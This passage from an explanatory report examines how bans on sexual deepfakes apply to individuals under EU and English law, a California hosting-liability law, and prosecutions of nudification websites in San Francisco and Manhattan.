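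It is also unclear how far the ban applies to individuals. Bouchaud and Semenzin say it covers users who make the images, while CaraComp's *EU AI Act Deepfakes* (2026) says it targets the companies that build the tools. The AI Act places no obligations on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so someone making the images at home for personal use is probably outside the ban. A separate EU directive requires member states to criminalize sexual deepfakes by June 2027, but only those made available to the public.

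Under a California law in effect since January 2026, a business that keeps a deepfake pornography service running, for example by hosting it or processing its payments, can face civil penalties if it receives evidence of what the service does and still supplies it 30 days later. The business doesn't have to monitor anyone in advance, so somebody has to find the service and send the evidence before penalties can apply.

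Prosecutors have had some success against websites. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites in August 2024, and by June 2025, 10 of the sites were offline or no longer available in California. In September 2026 Manhattan's district attorney seized 12 sites that hosted sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people, according to gen-ai.news' *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026). Neither figure measures how many visitors went to other sites.

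Laws against individuals are harder to enforce when nobody else sees the picture. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that, as the legal consequences of sharing sexual deepfakes have grown, some users have begun learning to make them in private. A creation offense would cover those users, at least in England and Wales, but police would usually find out only if a user showed somebody the picture or was investigated for something else.
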